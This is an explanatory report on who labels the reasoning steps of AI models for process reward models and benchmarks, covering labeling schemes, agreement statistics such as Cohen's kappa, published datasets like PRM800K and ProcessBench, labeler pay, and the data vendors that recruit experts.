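# Who labels the reasoning steps of AI models, what they are paid, and how accurate they are

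## What are step-level labels, and how is their quality measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out their reasoning on a hard problem before they answer it. A step-level label is a person's judgment of whether one step of that reasoning is correct, incorrect or, in some schemes, neutral. AI developers and academic researchers collect these labels mainly in mathematics and the sciences, where most steps are fairly clearly right or wrong. A labeler is anyone who supplies these labels, whatever their job title or contract. An expert is a labeler with graduate training or professional experience in the field of the problem, though studies define the term differently.

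### One solution, labeled three ways

A shop cuts the price of a jacket by 20%, then cuts the reduced price by a further 10%. The jacket now costs 72 dollars. What did it cost at first? The right answer is 100 dollars. Suppose a model writes:

1. The shop cut the price twice, by 20% and then by 10%.
2. Call the original price p. After the first cut the jacket cost 0.8p.
3. The two cuts add up to 30%, so the final price is 0.7p.
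4. The final price is 72 dollars, so 0.7p = 72.
5. Therefore p = 72 / 0.7, or about 102.86 dollars.

The mistake is in step 3. The second cut applies to the reduced price, so the final price is 0.9 × 0.8p, which is 0.72p.

| Step | By final answer | By first error | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no label | correct | neutral |
| 2 | no label | correct | correct |
| 3 | no label | incorrect | incorrect |
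| 4 | no label | no label | depends on the rule |
| 5 | incorrect | no label | depends on the rule |

Checking the final answer gives a single correct verdict, but it doesn't show that the first two steps were sound. In first-error labeling, the labeler reads the steps in order and stops at the first incorrect one. Step-by-step labeling requires a verdict on every step. This method labels step 1 neutral because it only restates the problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) defines a neutral step as one that is sound and easy to check but makes no progress toward the solution.

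Process supervision means training or checking a model with verdicts on its steps, while outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Software can often check a final answer against a key at almost no cost, so process supervision needs to bring enough added benefit to justify its expense.

### What the labels are for

The first use of step-level labels is to train a process reward model (PRM), a second model that predicts whether each step is correct. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the predicted probabilities for its steps. If a PRM gave the steps of the jacket solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.6, the product would be about 0.02, and a solution without the bad third step would score much higher. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of many attempts, or to reward another model as it learns by trial and error.

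The gain from step-level supervision over outcome supervision depends on whether one counts wrong final answers or reasoning errors. On grade-school word problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found nearly equal rates of wrong final answers for the two methods. But a model that learned only from final answers made a reasoning error in 19.8% of its right-answer solutions, compared with 11.4% for a model that learned from worked human solutions. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels (the PRM800K dataset), and found a gain in final answers too. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, using a process reward model (PRM) to choose among 100 attempts gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. However, the two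 reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, and in the tightly controlled version of the comparison, a large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that outcome-only reward models still dominate in practice, and describes many ways to produce step labels by machine.

Researchers also use human step labels to test automatic verifiers. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether AI models can find the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions labeled by human experts. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash detected 93.5% of the reasoning errors that human labelers had marked in solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 83% of those in solutions with a right one.

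A third use is auditing, which looks for wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest olympiad set. Those solutions came from models dating from 2024 or earlier. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions by the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained an error. Most of these errors did little harm because the model repaired them later, they concerned a side remark, or the answer came out the same regardless. The argument itself failed in only two solutions. One question asked which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when the player fits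 a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but the reason it gave was about amplitude, not frequency.

Some doubtful solutions contain no false steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level experts judge 300 whole solutions for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2%, but the researchers had deliberately included many suspect cases, so the figure is not a rate for model output in general. In one example, the problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut, but every step is true, and the match does settle the answer because a number has only one prime factorization. Someone marking steps for errors would pass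 the solution, and whether it should fail depends on what one thinks the problem was meant to test.

### Why a step is harder to judge than an answer

Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six labelers independently mark the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of labelers agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9% on whether the solution contained any error, but only 43.4% on which step contained the first error. Some of this drop is expected, because a question with ten possible answers leaves more room to disagree than a yes-or-no question. Still, counting neighboring steps as a match raised agreement only to 64.3%. The sample of 18 solutions is also small.

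A model may take an approach that appears in no textbook, and the labeler has to work out whether it can succeed before judging any single step. The doctoral-level labelers in ProcessBench did not have to solve the problems themselves, but Zheng and colleagues report that they still hesitated when unsure of the right approach, which hurt both speed and quality, so they were given reference solutions. Lightman and colleagues supplied only the final answer, to avoid steering labelers toward one approach. Knowing the answer can also make labelers less alert, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct final answers. Uesato and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty. A wrong final answer usually points to a fairly clear mistake, but when the final answer is right, it can be hard to tell whether any step is wrong.

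Labelers must also judge gaps in the reasoning. Depending on the problem, the line "by symmetry, it is enough to check one case" can be a routine shortcut or the step where the proof fails, and the labeler has to know which. Published guidelines treat gaps differently. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim without proof as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Lightman and colleagues told labelers to mark even a correct step as negative if they could not easily verify its computations. A scheme for scoring whole proofs allows an intermediate score. The mathematicians who scored proofs for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) gave 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0 for a fatally flawed one, and 0.5 for one with sound logic but missing or slightly wrong details.

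Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the physics pilot. Models often try an approach and drop it when it fails. Yeadon and colleagues settled on counting any false statement made during the attempt as an error, but not the abandoned attempt itself.

The last difficulty is inheritance, the reason for the open cells in the table above. Step 5 of the jacket solution divides 72 by 0.7 correctly. The 0.7 should never have been there. Researchers have resolved this in incompatible ways:

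- Judge each step on its own terms, given what came before. Steps 4 and 5 are then correct.
- Judge a later step by the use it makes of the error. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, a step that merely restates the current position can still be correct, but one that relies on the false claim to advance the argument is incorrect. Steps 4 and 5 both fail.
- Label the solution so far instead of the single step. Uesato and colleagues did this, and so does *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026). Once step 3 goes wrong, every longer stretch of the solution contains an error.
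- Throw the rest away, as in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), which keeps nothing after the first incorrect step.

So the same five lines can enter a dataset with one incorrect label in five, three in five, or one in three. Software can also hide the choice. In the labeling tool described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a labeler in first-error mode clicks one step, and the program marks every earlier step correct and every later step incorrect. A reader who sees five labels may assume that a person judged all five steps.

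First-error labeling avoids most of this and takes less work. Lightman and colleagues point out that labelers without an answer key already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location adds little work.

### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

A gold label is a reference verdict that researchers use to score labelers. Researchers either set it themselves or obtain it through adjudication, in which another reviewer or a discussion settles a disagreement. Accuracy is the share of items on which a labeler matches the gold labels. In a qualification test, candidates label items that have gold labels and must reach a set accuracy before they start paid work. A gold label can include more than one step. For their checks, Lightman and colleagues marked which steps a labeler could reasonably call incorrect.

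Gold labels are expensive, so researchers often measure inter-annotator agreement instead, by giving the same items to two labelers and comparing. Here is an invented example with 100 steps:

| | B says correct | B says incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says correct | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| A says incorrect | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A and B gave the same label to 84 + 4 steps, so their percentage agreement is 88%. That sounds good until one asks how often they would have matched by chance. Each calls 90% of steps correct. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of steps and both would say "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the labelers actually covered:

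kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for step labels because most steps in most solutions are correct. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two labels are split 95 to 5. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so an observed 90% is worse than chance. They also note that raw agreement tends to rise when there are fewer labels to choose from, so percentage agreement on whether a solution contains an error isn't directly comparable with percentage agreement on which step is wrong. Kappa helps with both problems, but researchers still disagree about what value is high enough, and a rare label tends to lower it.

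Labels can be inaccurate even when agreement is high. Suppose a careful researcher sets gold labels for the same 100 steps and finds ten errors: four that A and B both flagged, three that only A flagged, one that only B flagged, and two that neither flagged. The last two count toward agreement even though both labelers got them wrong. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. In step labeling, a common misconception or a faulty answer key could lead both labelers to the same mistake.

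An accuracy figure means little without the share of steps that were wrong. In the example, A matches the gold labels on 94 steps and B on 90. A labeler who marked all 100 steps as correct without reading them would also score 90, but would catch none of the ten errors, while B caught five. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong steps caught and the share of correct steps passed, is about 0.72 for B and 0.50 for the labeler who didn't read the steps.

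The reference answers and labels used to score labelers can also be wrong, so a labeler who is right sometimes loses accuracy for disagreeing with them. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective. For their own reference labels, the lead author had to rule on 42 of 237 solutions.

Labelers' pay, expertise and time could plausibly affect these measures. Pay affects who takes the job and who stays in it. Expertise should help most with unfamiliar arguments and gaps in the reasoning, and much less with arithmetic. Time limits how much of the working a labeler can redo rather than skim. AI companies seldom publish any of this information for step labeling, so much of the evidence has to come from academic datasets and similar kinds of data work.

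## Who labeled the published step-level datasets?

The fullest accounts of who labels reasoning steps come from papers that introduce a dataset or benchmark. The labelers range from people with no background in the subject to mathematicians with doctoral training. Most of these papers explain how the researchers tested labelers and handled disagreements, but very few report what the labelers earned.

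### DeepMind's word problems, 2022

Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the test that Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used to select labelers for grade-school word problems. Candidates had to mark at least three of four model-generated solutions correctly. The test used only solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake. The paper doesn't say where the candidates came from or what education they had.

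Those who qualified saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Early on, the labelers also had to write a corrected version of the bad step. The researchers dropped this task because they found it hard to explain precisely. Some labelers stuck too closely to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid route. Agreement on rewrites was also hard to measure.

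A test of only four solutions is coarse. A candidate who finds the right step 60% of the time has about a 48% chance of passing by getting at least three right (4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴). The researchers later gave 20% of the training problems to two labelers each and removed anyone whose agreement rate on those problems was below 75%. This removed 4 of the 21 labelers and 21% of the training labels. A labeler's low agreement could be the other person's fault, but when the researchers checked the disputed solutions by hand, they found that the removed labelers had typically made the errors. After this and some other cleaning, 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions remained.

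Some labels were still wrong. In one case, a labeler rejected a solution because it had a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers considered the solution correct.

Uesato and colleagues report that an ethics committee reviewed the pay rates and that DeepMind's policy required at least the living wage for the labeler's location. They give no figure, and readers can't calculate one without knowing where the labelers lived.

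### Why 87% agreement can go with a kappa of 0.34

Uesato and colleagues found that pairs of labelers picked the same first incorrect step 92% of the time on the training set, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. On the test set, labelers had to agree only on whether the whole solution was correct, and they did so 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34.

The kappa formula from the previous section can be turned round to give the agreement expected by chance:

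expected = (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the training set this is (0.92 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915), or about 6%. For the test set it is (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 80%. The test set labelers had many steps to choose from and would seldom have picked the same one by luck.

Chance agreement was so high on the test set because the labelers marked most solutions correct. The researchers tested only solutions with a right final answer, and few of those contained a mistake. If two labelers each mark a share q of the solutions correct, they will agree by chance on q² + (1 − q)² of them. That comes to 80% when q is about 0.89. The counts below are a reconstruction for 200 solutions, not published data, but they reproduce both of the published figures:

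| | B says correct | B says error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says correct | 165 | 13 | 178 |
| A says error | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The labelers agree on 174 of 200 solutions, or 87%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.804, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.34. Nearly all of the solutions they agree on are ones where neither found an error. At least one labeler found an error in 35 solutions, and both did in only 9 of those.

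This matters because the study's main measure was how often a solution with a right answer contains a reasoning error. For each of ten models, Uesato and colleagues give a range. The low end counts only solutions in which both labelers found an error, and the high end counts those in which either one did. The model with the fewest reasoning errors had a reported rate of 3.4% and a range of 0 to 6.8%, so the two labelers never faulted the same solution. The two other models compared in the previous section, with error rates of 19.8% and 11.4%, have ranges of 7.9 to 31.7% and 4.8 to 18.0%. The model that learned only from final answers does worse at both ends of the range, but the gap is about 3 points if both labelers must agree and almost 14 if one is enough.

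The 92% is biased upward because Uesato and colleagues calculated it on the same problems they had used to identify and remove the labelers who disagreed most. They acknowledge this but expect the effect to be small, because labelers fell fairly clearly into a high-agreement group and a low-agreement group.

### OpenAI's PRM800K, 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about a hundred times as many labels, on harder problems, but disclosed less about the labelers. They thank "the team at Scale" in their acknowledgments, meaning Scale AI, a data vendor that recruits labelers and sells their work to AI developers, but don't state the number of labelers, their qualifications or their pay.

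The public release of PRM800K includes the instructions for labelers and records the submission time, the time spent and an anonymous labeler code for each labeled solution. In one example, a labeler spent a little over four and a half minutes on a solution about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and found the first error in the third step, where the model had factored 200,000 incorrectly. From these records, outsiders can study how long the work took and how much each person did, but they can't connect this to pay or education.

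The project had two phases. In the first, the model generated several versions of each next step, and the labeler rated them all. If every version was bad, the labeler could write a better one. This was slow because many versions were repetitive and labelers spent a lot of time labeling long, uninteresting solutions. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the dataset. In the second, labelers received complete solutions and stopped at the first bad step.

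Before the second phase, every labeler had to mark 30 screening questions and match the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time, which means getting at least 23 right if each question counts once. A labeler who is right 60% of the time would pass on about 4% of attempts, compared with 48% for DeepMind's four-solution test. A labeler who is right 90% of the time would almost always pass either test. The longer test costs more to run, but it screens out far more mediocre labelers.

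OpenAI kept checking the labelers' work after that. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 problems with known answers in with the ordinary ones. They removed labelers whose quality dropped too far and used the common mistakes to write teaching material for the rest.

Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues say that seeing the answer can help people notice their own misunderstandings. In the second phase, the researchers chose solutions that their best reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer, and only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer. A labeler who saw that the model's answer didn't match the correct one usually knew there was a mistake to find. The labelers of DeepMind's test set had no such clue, because all of their solutions ended with the right answer.

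In total OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions for training. The researchers dropped labels from the quality checks and labels on tasks that the labeler couldn't complete, so the missing quarter isn't the share of bad labels. A labeler could report a problem as broken, or give up if it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear.

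The accuracy of the 800,000 remaining labels is unknown. The 75% threshold is only a minimum for entry, and the paper doesn't report how labelers scored on the hidden checks or how often they agreed with one another. Someone could probably calculate both from the raw release, which includes the check questions and shows who answered them, since many labelers answered the same questions.

### From laypeople to doctoral mathematicians

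Later projects differ most in how much education they asked labelers to have. The labelers for *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had no expertise in the subject and worked from written guidelines. At least three people marked each solution, stopping at the first mistake. As at OpenAI, most of the solutions had a wrong final answer (255 of the 300 for each task).

Schoolteachers did similar work for *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), though they marked students' solutions instead of a model's. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The teachers had to be native English speakers with at least 500 earlier submissions on the site and an acceptance rate above 98%. They lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and had taught for 12 years on average. In each session, a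 teacher did a practice problem and then marked five solutions, picking the exact step with the error and sorting the error into one of eight categories. They earned at least 20 dollars an hour, which is one of the few published hourly rates for marking reasoning steps.

For ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 solutions described in the previous section, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba wanted doctoral-level mathematicians. Candidates had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Three labelers marked each solution independently. If they didn't all name the same first error, or all find none, the researchers added a fourth labeler and, if needed, a fifth, until three agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

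They threw out about 30%, with reference solutions on hand and doctoral-level labelers doing the marking. Agreement on the rest depended heavily on difficulty. The table shows how often the first three labelers were unanimous:

| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
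| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns is expected, because labelers agree on an error only if they name the same step. The percentages also leave out the 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. The first three labelers, all doctoral-level, independently reached the same verdict on about 66% of the solutions that were kept, after weighting each group by its size. With the discarded solutions included, the figure drops to roughly 46%.

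Majority voting also lets contested labels into the benchmark. About 26.6% of the Omni-MATH solutions labeled as containing an error needed all five labelers, so two of the five had given a different verdict. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on olympiad problems, and that the discarded solutions may have been especially hard, in which case the benchmark underrepresents the cases where even trained mathematicians struggle. They don't report pay or the number of labelers.

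### Ninety minutes per solution

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most labor-intensive of these projects and one of the best described. It collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems, many of which ask for a proof. The labelers came from Turing, another data vendor. The introduction describes them as PhD-level experts, but according to an appendix, only 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

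The researchers first marked three solutions and revised the instructions with the labelers over several rounds. Each solution then went to one labeler for marking, followed by three rounds of review. Labelers had the official solution, with a warning that other valid approaches might exist. They could also use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models, though only as aids. No other project described here reported giving labelers this much help.

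The rules were strict. If a proof said that one case followed "by a similar argument" to another, the labeler had to check that it did. The labeler also had to mark every step that relied on an error as incorrect, which helps explain why 780 of the 1,860 steps in the final dataset are marked incorrect.

Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. The longest took up to four hours. For 200 solutions, that makes 300 hours of marking and 210 of review, which fits the "over 500 hours" that Pandit and colleagues report. This suggests that the 63 minutes cover all three review rounds together. Across 1,860 steps, the total comes to about 16 minutes per label.

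Three rounds of review should catch many mistakes, but they don't measure agreement between labelers, because reviewers work from the first labeler's verdicts and may be swayed by them. Pandit and colleagues don't report how often reviewers changed a label. It would also help to know how much labelers relied on language models, since the benchmark tests whether such models can find errors in proofs. If a labeler got help from a model similar to the one being tested, both might miss the same mistakes, and the tested model's score would be too high.

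### A total cost, but no wage

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a monetary figure, which most papers omit. Its labels are coarser than the others in this section, because the labelers judged whole problems and whole answers, and for a wrong one they gave the type of the earliest error instead of a verdict on each step. The work is still similar enough to be useful here, since the labeler has to find the first place where the reasoning goes wrong.

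Thirty graduate students in science and engineering did the labeling, with ten reviewers. To qualify, they needed strong English reading skills, a high enough mathematics score on their university entrance exam, and the core undergraduate courses in mathematics. They solved each problem themselves before judging it, and could use calculators and reference works. The researchers excluded the work of anyone whose labels matched the final adjudicated labels less than 90% of the time. OpenAI's threshold was lower, at 75%, but the two were measured on different tasks.

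Labelers agreed less as the problems got harder. Liang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works for more than two labelers. Kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.87 on problems based on grade-school material and 0.76 on those based on competition mathematics. They left out items with several independent errors that had no clear order, so the final dataset lacks some of the most debatable cases.

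The whole effort took two months and cost about $50,000. Liang and colleagues don't report how many hours the 40 people worked, so the hourly wage is unknown. If all the money was split equally among them, each person received $1,250. That would be about $31 an hour for 40 hours of work, or about $4 an hour for 300 hours.

### Labelers who repair the reasoning

Scale AI, which OpenAI thanked for its help with PRM800K, has also published its own step-labeled benchmark, *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025). Labelers followed a model as it answered questions using tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. One example question is whether meat consumption correlates with heart attacks across countries. To answer it, the model has to look up the figures for every country and then run a regression.

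The model first proposed a plan, and the labeler approved or changed it. At each later step, the labeler judged three parts separately: the model's reasoning, its choice of tool, and what it typed into the tool. The labeler had to rewrite any part that was wrong, and the model continued from the corrected version, so no later step rested on an uncorrected mistake. Rewriting is more work for the labeler. DeepMind had tried it and dropped it, and OpenAI kept it only for the first phase of PRM800K. But with a live tool, the labeler can run the correction and see whether it works, which is much harder to do with a line in a proof.

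ToolComp contains 1,731 step labels for 485 questions. The researchers inspected every example by hand and had faulty ones redone, then reviewed the whole set with three "trusted annotators". Finally, they ran four leading models on the questions and reexamined those where every model disagreed with the reference answer. This check finds many mistakes with little work, but it misses any wrong reference answer that at least one of the models also gave.

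Nath and colleagues don't say how many people did the original labeling, how Scale chose them, what they had studied or what they earned, though Scale presumably had this information.

### Physics, chemistry and biology

Step-labeled datasets in science are scarcer, and their labelers are harder to compare because researchers use the word "expert" differently. The experts who labeled the science part of *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, had a bachelor's degree in computer science, physics, biology or chemistry, and each worked in their own subject. A bachelor's degree alone doesn't make someone an expert by the definition used in this report. The labelers for a separate part on logic came from an annotation company and also had bachelor's degrees. Both groups had to pass a competency test and go through training.

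Three labelers marked the first incorrect step in each solution and named the type of error. When they disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons. The researchers kept only solutions on which a majority agreed. Seeing the other verdicts can help a labeler catch an oversight, but it can also lead someone who was right to give in to two who were wrong, so agreement after the exchange is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement before it.

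DeltaBench, the dataset in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), used labelers with more advanced degrees. Seven people with master's degrees and three with doctorates labeled the chemistry solutions, and six with master's degrees and two with doctorates labeled the biology solutions. The researchers recruited some labelers directly as contractors and found the others through two outside suppliers. The labelers marked sections of long solutions instead of single steps. Three people labeled each solution, two reviewed it, and five more did spot checks across the dataset.

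The average cost was about 15 dollars per solution. Split evenly among the three labelers and two reviewers, that would be 3 dollars each, with nothing left for the spot checkers or the suppliers. As with MathDebugger, the hourly wage depends on how long the work took. A labeler would have made 18 dollars an hour if each solution took ten minutes, but only 3 dollars if it took an hour.

### What the projects disclose

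Six of these projects describe their labeling in enough detail to compare side by side:

| Project | Labelers | Screening | Help | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Uesato and colleagues | 21 at first, 17 kept; education not stated | 3 of 4 test solutions, then 75% agreement | reference solution | living-wage policy, no rate | 92% on first error; 87% on whole solution |
| PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues | through Scale; number and education not stated | 75% on 30 questions, then hidden checks | final answer | not stated | not stated |
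| ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues | doctoral level; number not stated | exam and tutorial | reference solution | not stated | first three unanimous on 48% to 96%, by group |
| ToolComp, Nath and colleagues | not stated | not stated | the model's own tools | not stated | not stated |
| Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues | 52 through Turing, 35 with graduate degrees | Turing's selection, not described | official solution, web, software, language models | not stated | not stated |
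| MathDebugger, Liang and colleagues | 30 graduate students, 10 reviewers | exam scores and courses, then 90% accuracy | calculators, reference works | about 50,000 dollars in total | kappa 0.72 to 0.88 on correctness |

We can't tell from these projects whether better-paid labelers do better work, because the pay column is nearly empty. That would require hourly pay and accuracy for the same people, preferably with different people getting different rates for the same task. None of the six projects gives an hourly rate, and the teachers' 20 dollars is a minimum that applied to everyone, so it offers no comparison.

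Comparing the projects doesn't show how much expertise helps either, because they differed in other ways. DeepMind's labelers, whose education is unknown, agreed on the first error 92% of the time, while the doctoral-level labelers for ProcessBench were often split. But the ProcessBench labelers worked mostly on much harder problems, and a unanimous verdict required three people to agree, compared with two at DeepMind. ProcessBench also reports agreement only for the solutions it kept, and DeepMind only after removing its weakest labelers. None of these projects gave the same solutions, with the same help, to people with different training, as a fair test would require.

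It is also hard to say how rare good labelers are. Of the six, only DeepMind reports how many candidates failed, and its 23% pass rate comes from a short test on easy material. The pass rate for olympiad proofs could be far lower, or it could be higher if a vendor like Turing has already turned away the weakest applicants.

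## How do data companies recruit and vet expert labelers?

AI developers often let a data vendor decide who counts as an expert. The vendor finds the labelers, tests them and checks their work. Hard2Verify, for example, used 52 labelers chosen by the vendor Turing. Vendors publish little about step labeling. Most of the evidence concerns chemists, lawyers or screenwriters who write and grade material for chatbots, so one has to infer that mathematicians who mark proofs go through much the same process.

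### From AI developer to labeler

A job usually starts when an AI developer notices that its model is weak at, say, chemistry, and pays a vendor to find chemists. Once the chemists have produced a batch of data, the job pauses while the developer checks how the data affects the model. The job may resume with different instructions, or only for organic chemists, or the developer may go to another vendor. *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's 2026 investigation of the vendor Mercor for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes this cycle (excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*). A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that developers don't share their plans with vendors, so vendors leave labelers uninformed too.

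The labelers are independent contractors. They often don't know whose model they are working on, and their contracts let them describe the work only in broad terms. This makes vetting harder, because a mathematician who has marked a thousand proofs accurately for one vendor can't show that record to the next. The next vendor has to rely on a résumé and its own tests.

Data vendors can also recruit through other vendors. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor, then a largely automated staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers, according to Dzieza and Hayden Field's *Feeding the machine* (The Verge, 2025). So the vendor acknowledged in a research paper may not have chosen the labelers itself.

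### The vendors in late 2026

In *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026), Tara Milutis names Mercor, Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as platforms that supply specialists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Scale AI owns Outlier, and Surge AI owns DataAnnotation. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) also lists Turing. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, adds Invisible Technologies and Handshake, a student recruiting site that entered the market in 2025.

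| Vendor | Reported pool of people | Mathematics or science reasoning work on record |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI (Outlier) | more than 900,000 freelancers | step labels for PRM800K and ToolComp |
| Turing | over 3 million developers | olympiad step labels for Hard2Verify |
| Mercor | over 30,000 active; five million in its "network" | employs mathematics PhDs and biologists; no step-label project named |
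| Surge AI (DataAnnotation) | about one million | none named |
| Handshake | 18 million students and alumni | none named |
| Invisible Technologies | not stated | none named |
| micro1 | not stated | none named |

The figure for Outlier comes from noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), and Mercor's five million comes from TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The other pool sizes are in Contrary Research's profile of Mercor. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* mentions the mathematicians and biologists. Only Scale and Turing have a documented link to step labels, and in both cases the evidence is a published dataset. Vendors marked "None named" may still sell step labels, because confidentiality agreements would hide such work.

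The pool sizes are a poor guide to how many experts are available. Mercor's pool of five million is more than a hundred times the number of contractors it reported as active in October 2025, and even those contractors had little work on average. Mercor was paying out about $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour, which comes to some 17,600 hours a day, or about four hours a week for each of 30,000 people. This estimate is rough because the average rate may not be weighted by hours worked, but it fits Dzieza's account of vendors that keep a surplus of vetted people because an idle contractor costs them nothing.

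Vendors also use "expert" loosely. Scale advertises more than 700,000 "M.A.'s, Ph.D.'s, and college graduates", which would be true even if nearly all of them had only a bachelor's degree. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, but Hard2Verify (Pandit et al.) reports how many of Turing's labelers had graduate degrees.

A few large customers dominate the market. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures in Chinese from The Information, which found them in a financial document. These customers can leave quickly. OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, according to Contrary Research. But noyb still listed both as Scale customers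 in October 2026, so their current relationship is unclear.

Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. Forbes put the spending of the six largest at about $500 million a year, a figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The figure covers data labeling in general, and nobody has published the share spent on reasoning data.

### From general crowds to specialists

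Scale's request for 1,200 engineers is an early sign of the move toward specialists. Another is that OpenAI gave long research questions to biologists with doctorates. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information published one of these questions in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?*. The biologists had to summarize and compare the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring the effects of many non-coding DNA variants on gene expression. They then had to recommend one for testing thousands of variants on a budget under $50,000.

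At least 300 people answered such questions, at about two hours each, and one participant said that OpenAI was doing the same in physics, medicine, law and other fields. The date in the question and the article's subject suggest that this took place in late 2024 or early 2025. The participants wrote answers for a model to learn from and did not judge a model's steps, but the project shows that a developer could find hundreds of people with doctorates for scientific reasoning work.

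The clearest shift from generalists to specialists came at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which employed its labelers, called "tutors", directly. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 tutors, mostly generalists. The company announced plans to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, but the announcement doesn't show how many it later hired or how well they did.

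Data companies still hire people for general work. In late 2025, about 5,000 people worked on a Mercor project for Meta, tagging what appeared in Instagram videos, according to a graphic designer who worked on it. Some of them had skills the job didn't need. A worker in a vendor's pool may therefore have a graduate degree that is unrelated to their task.

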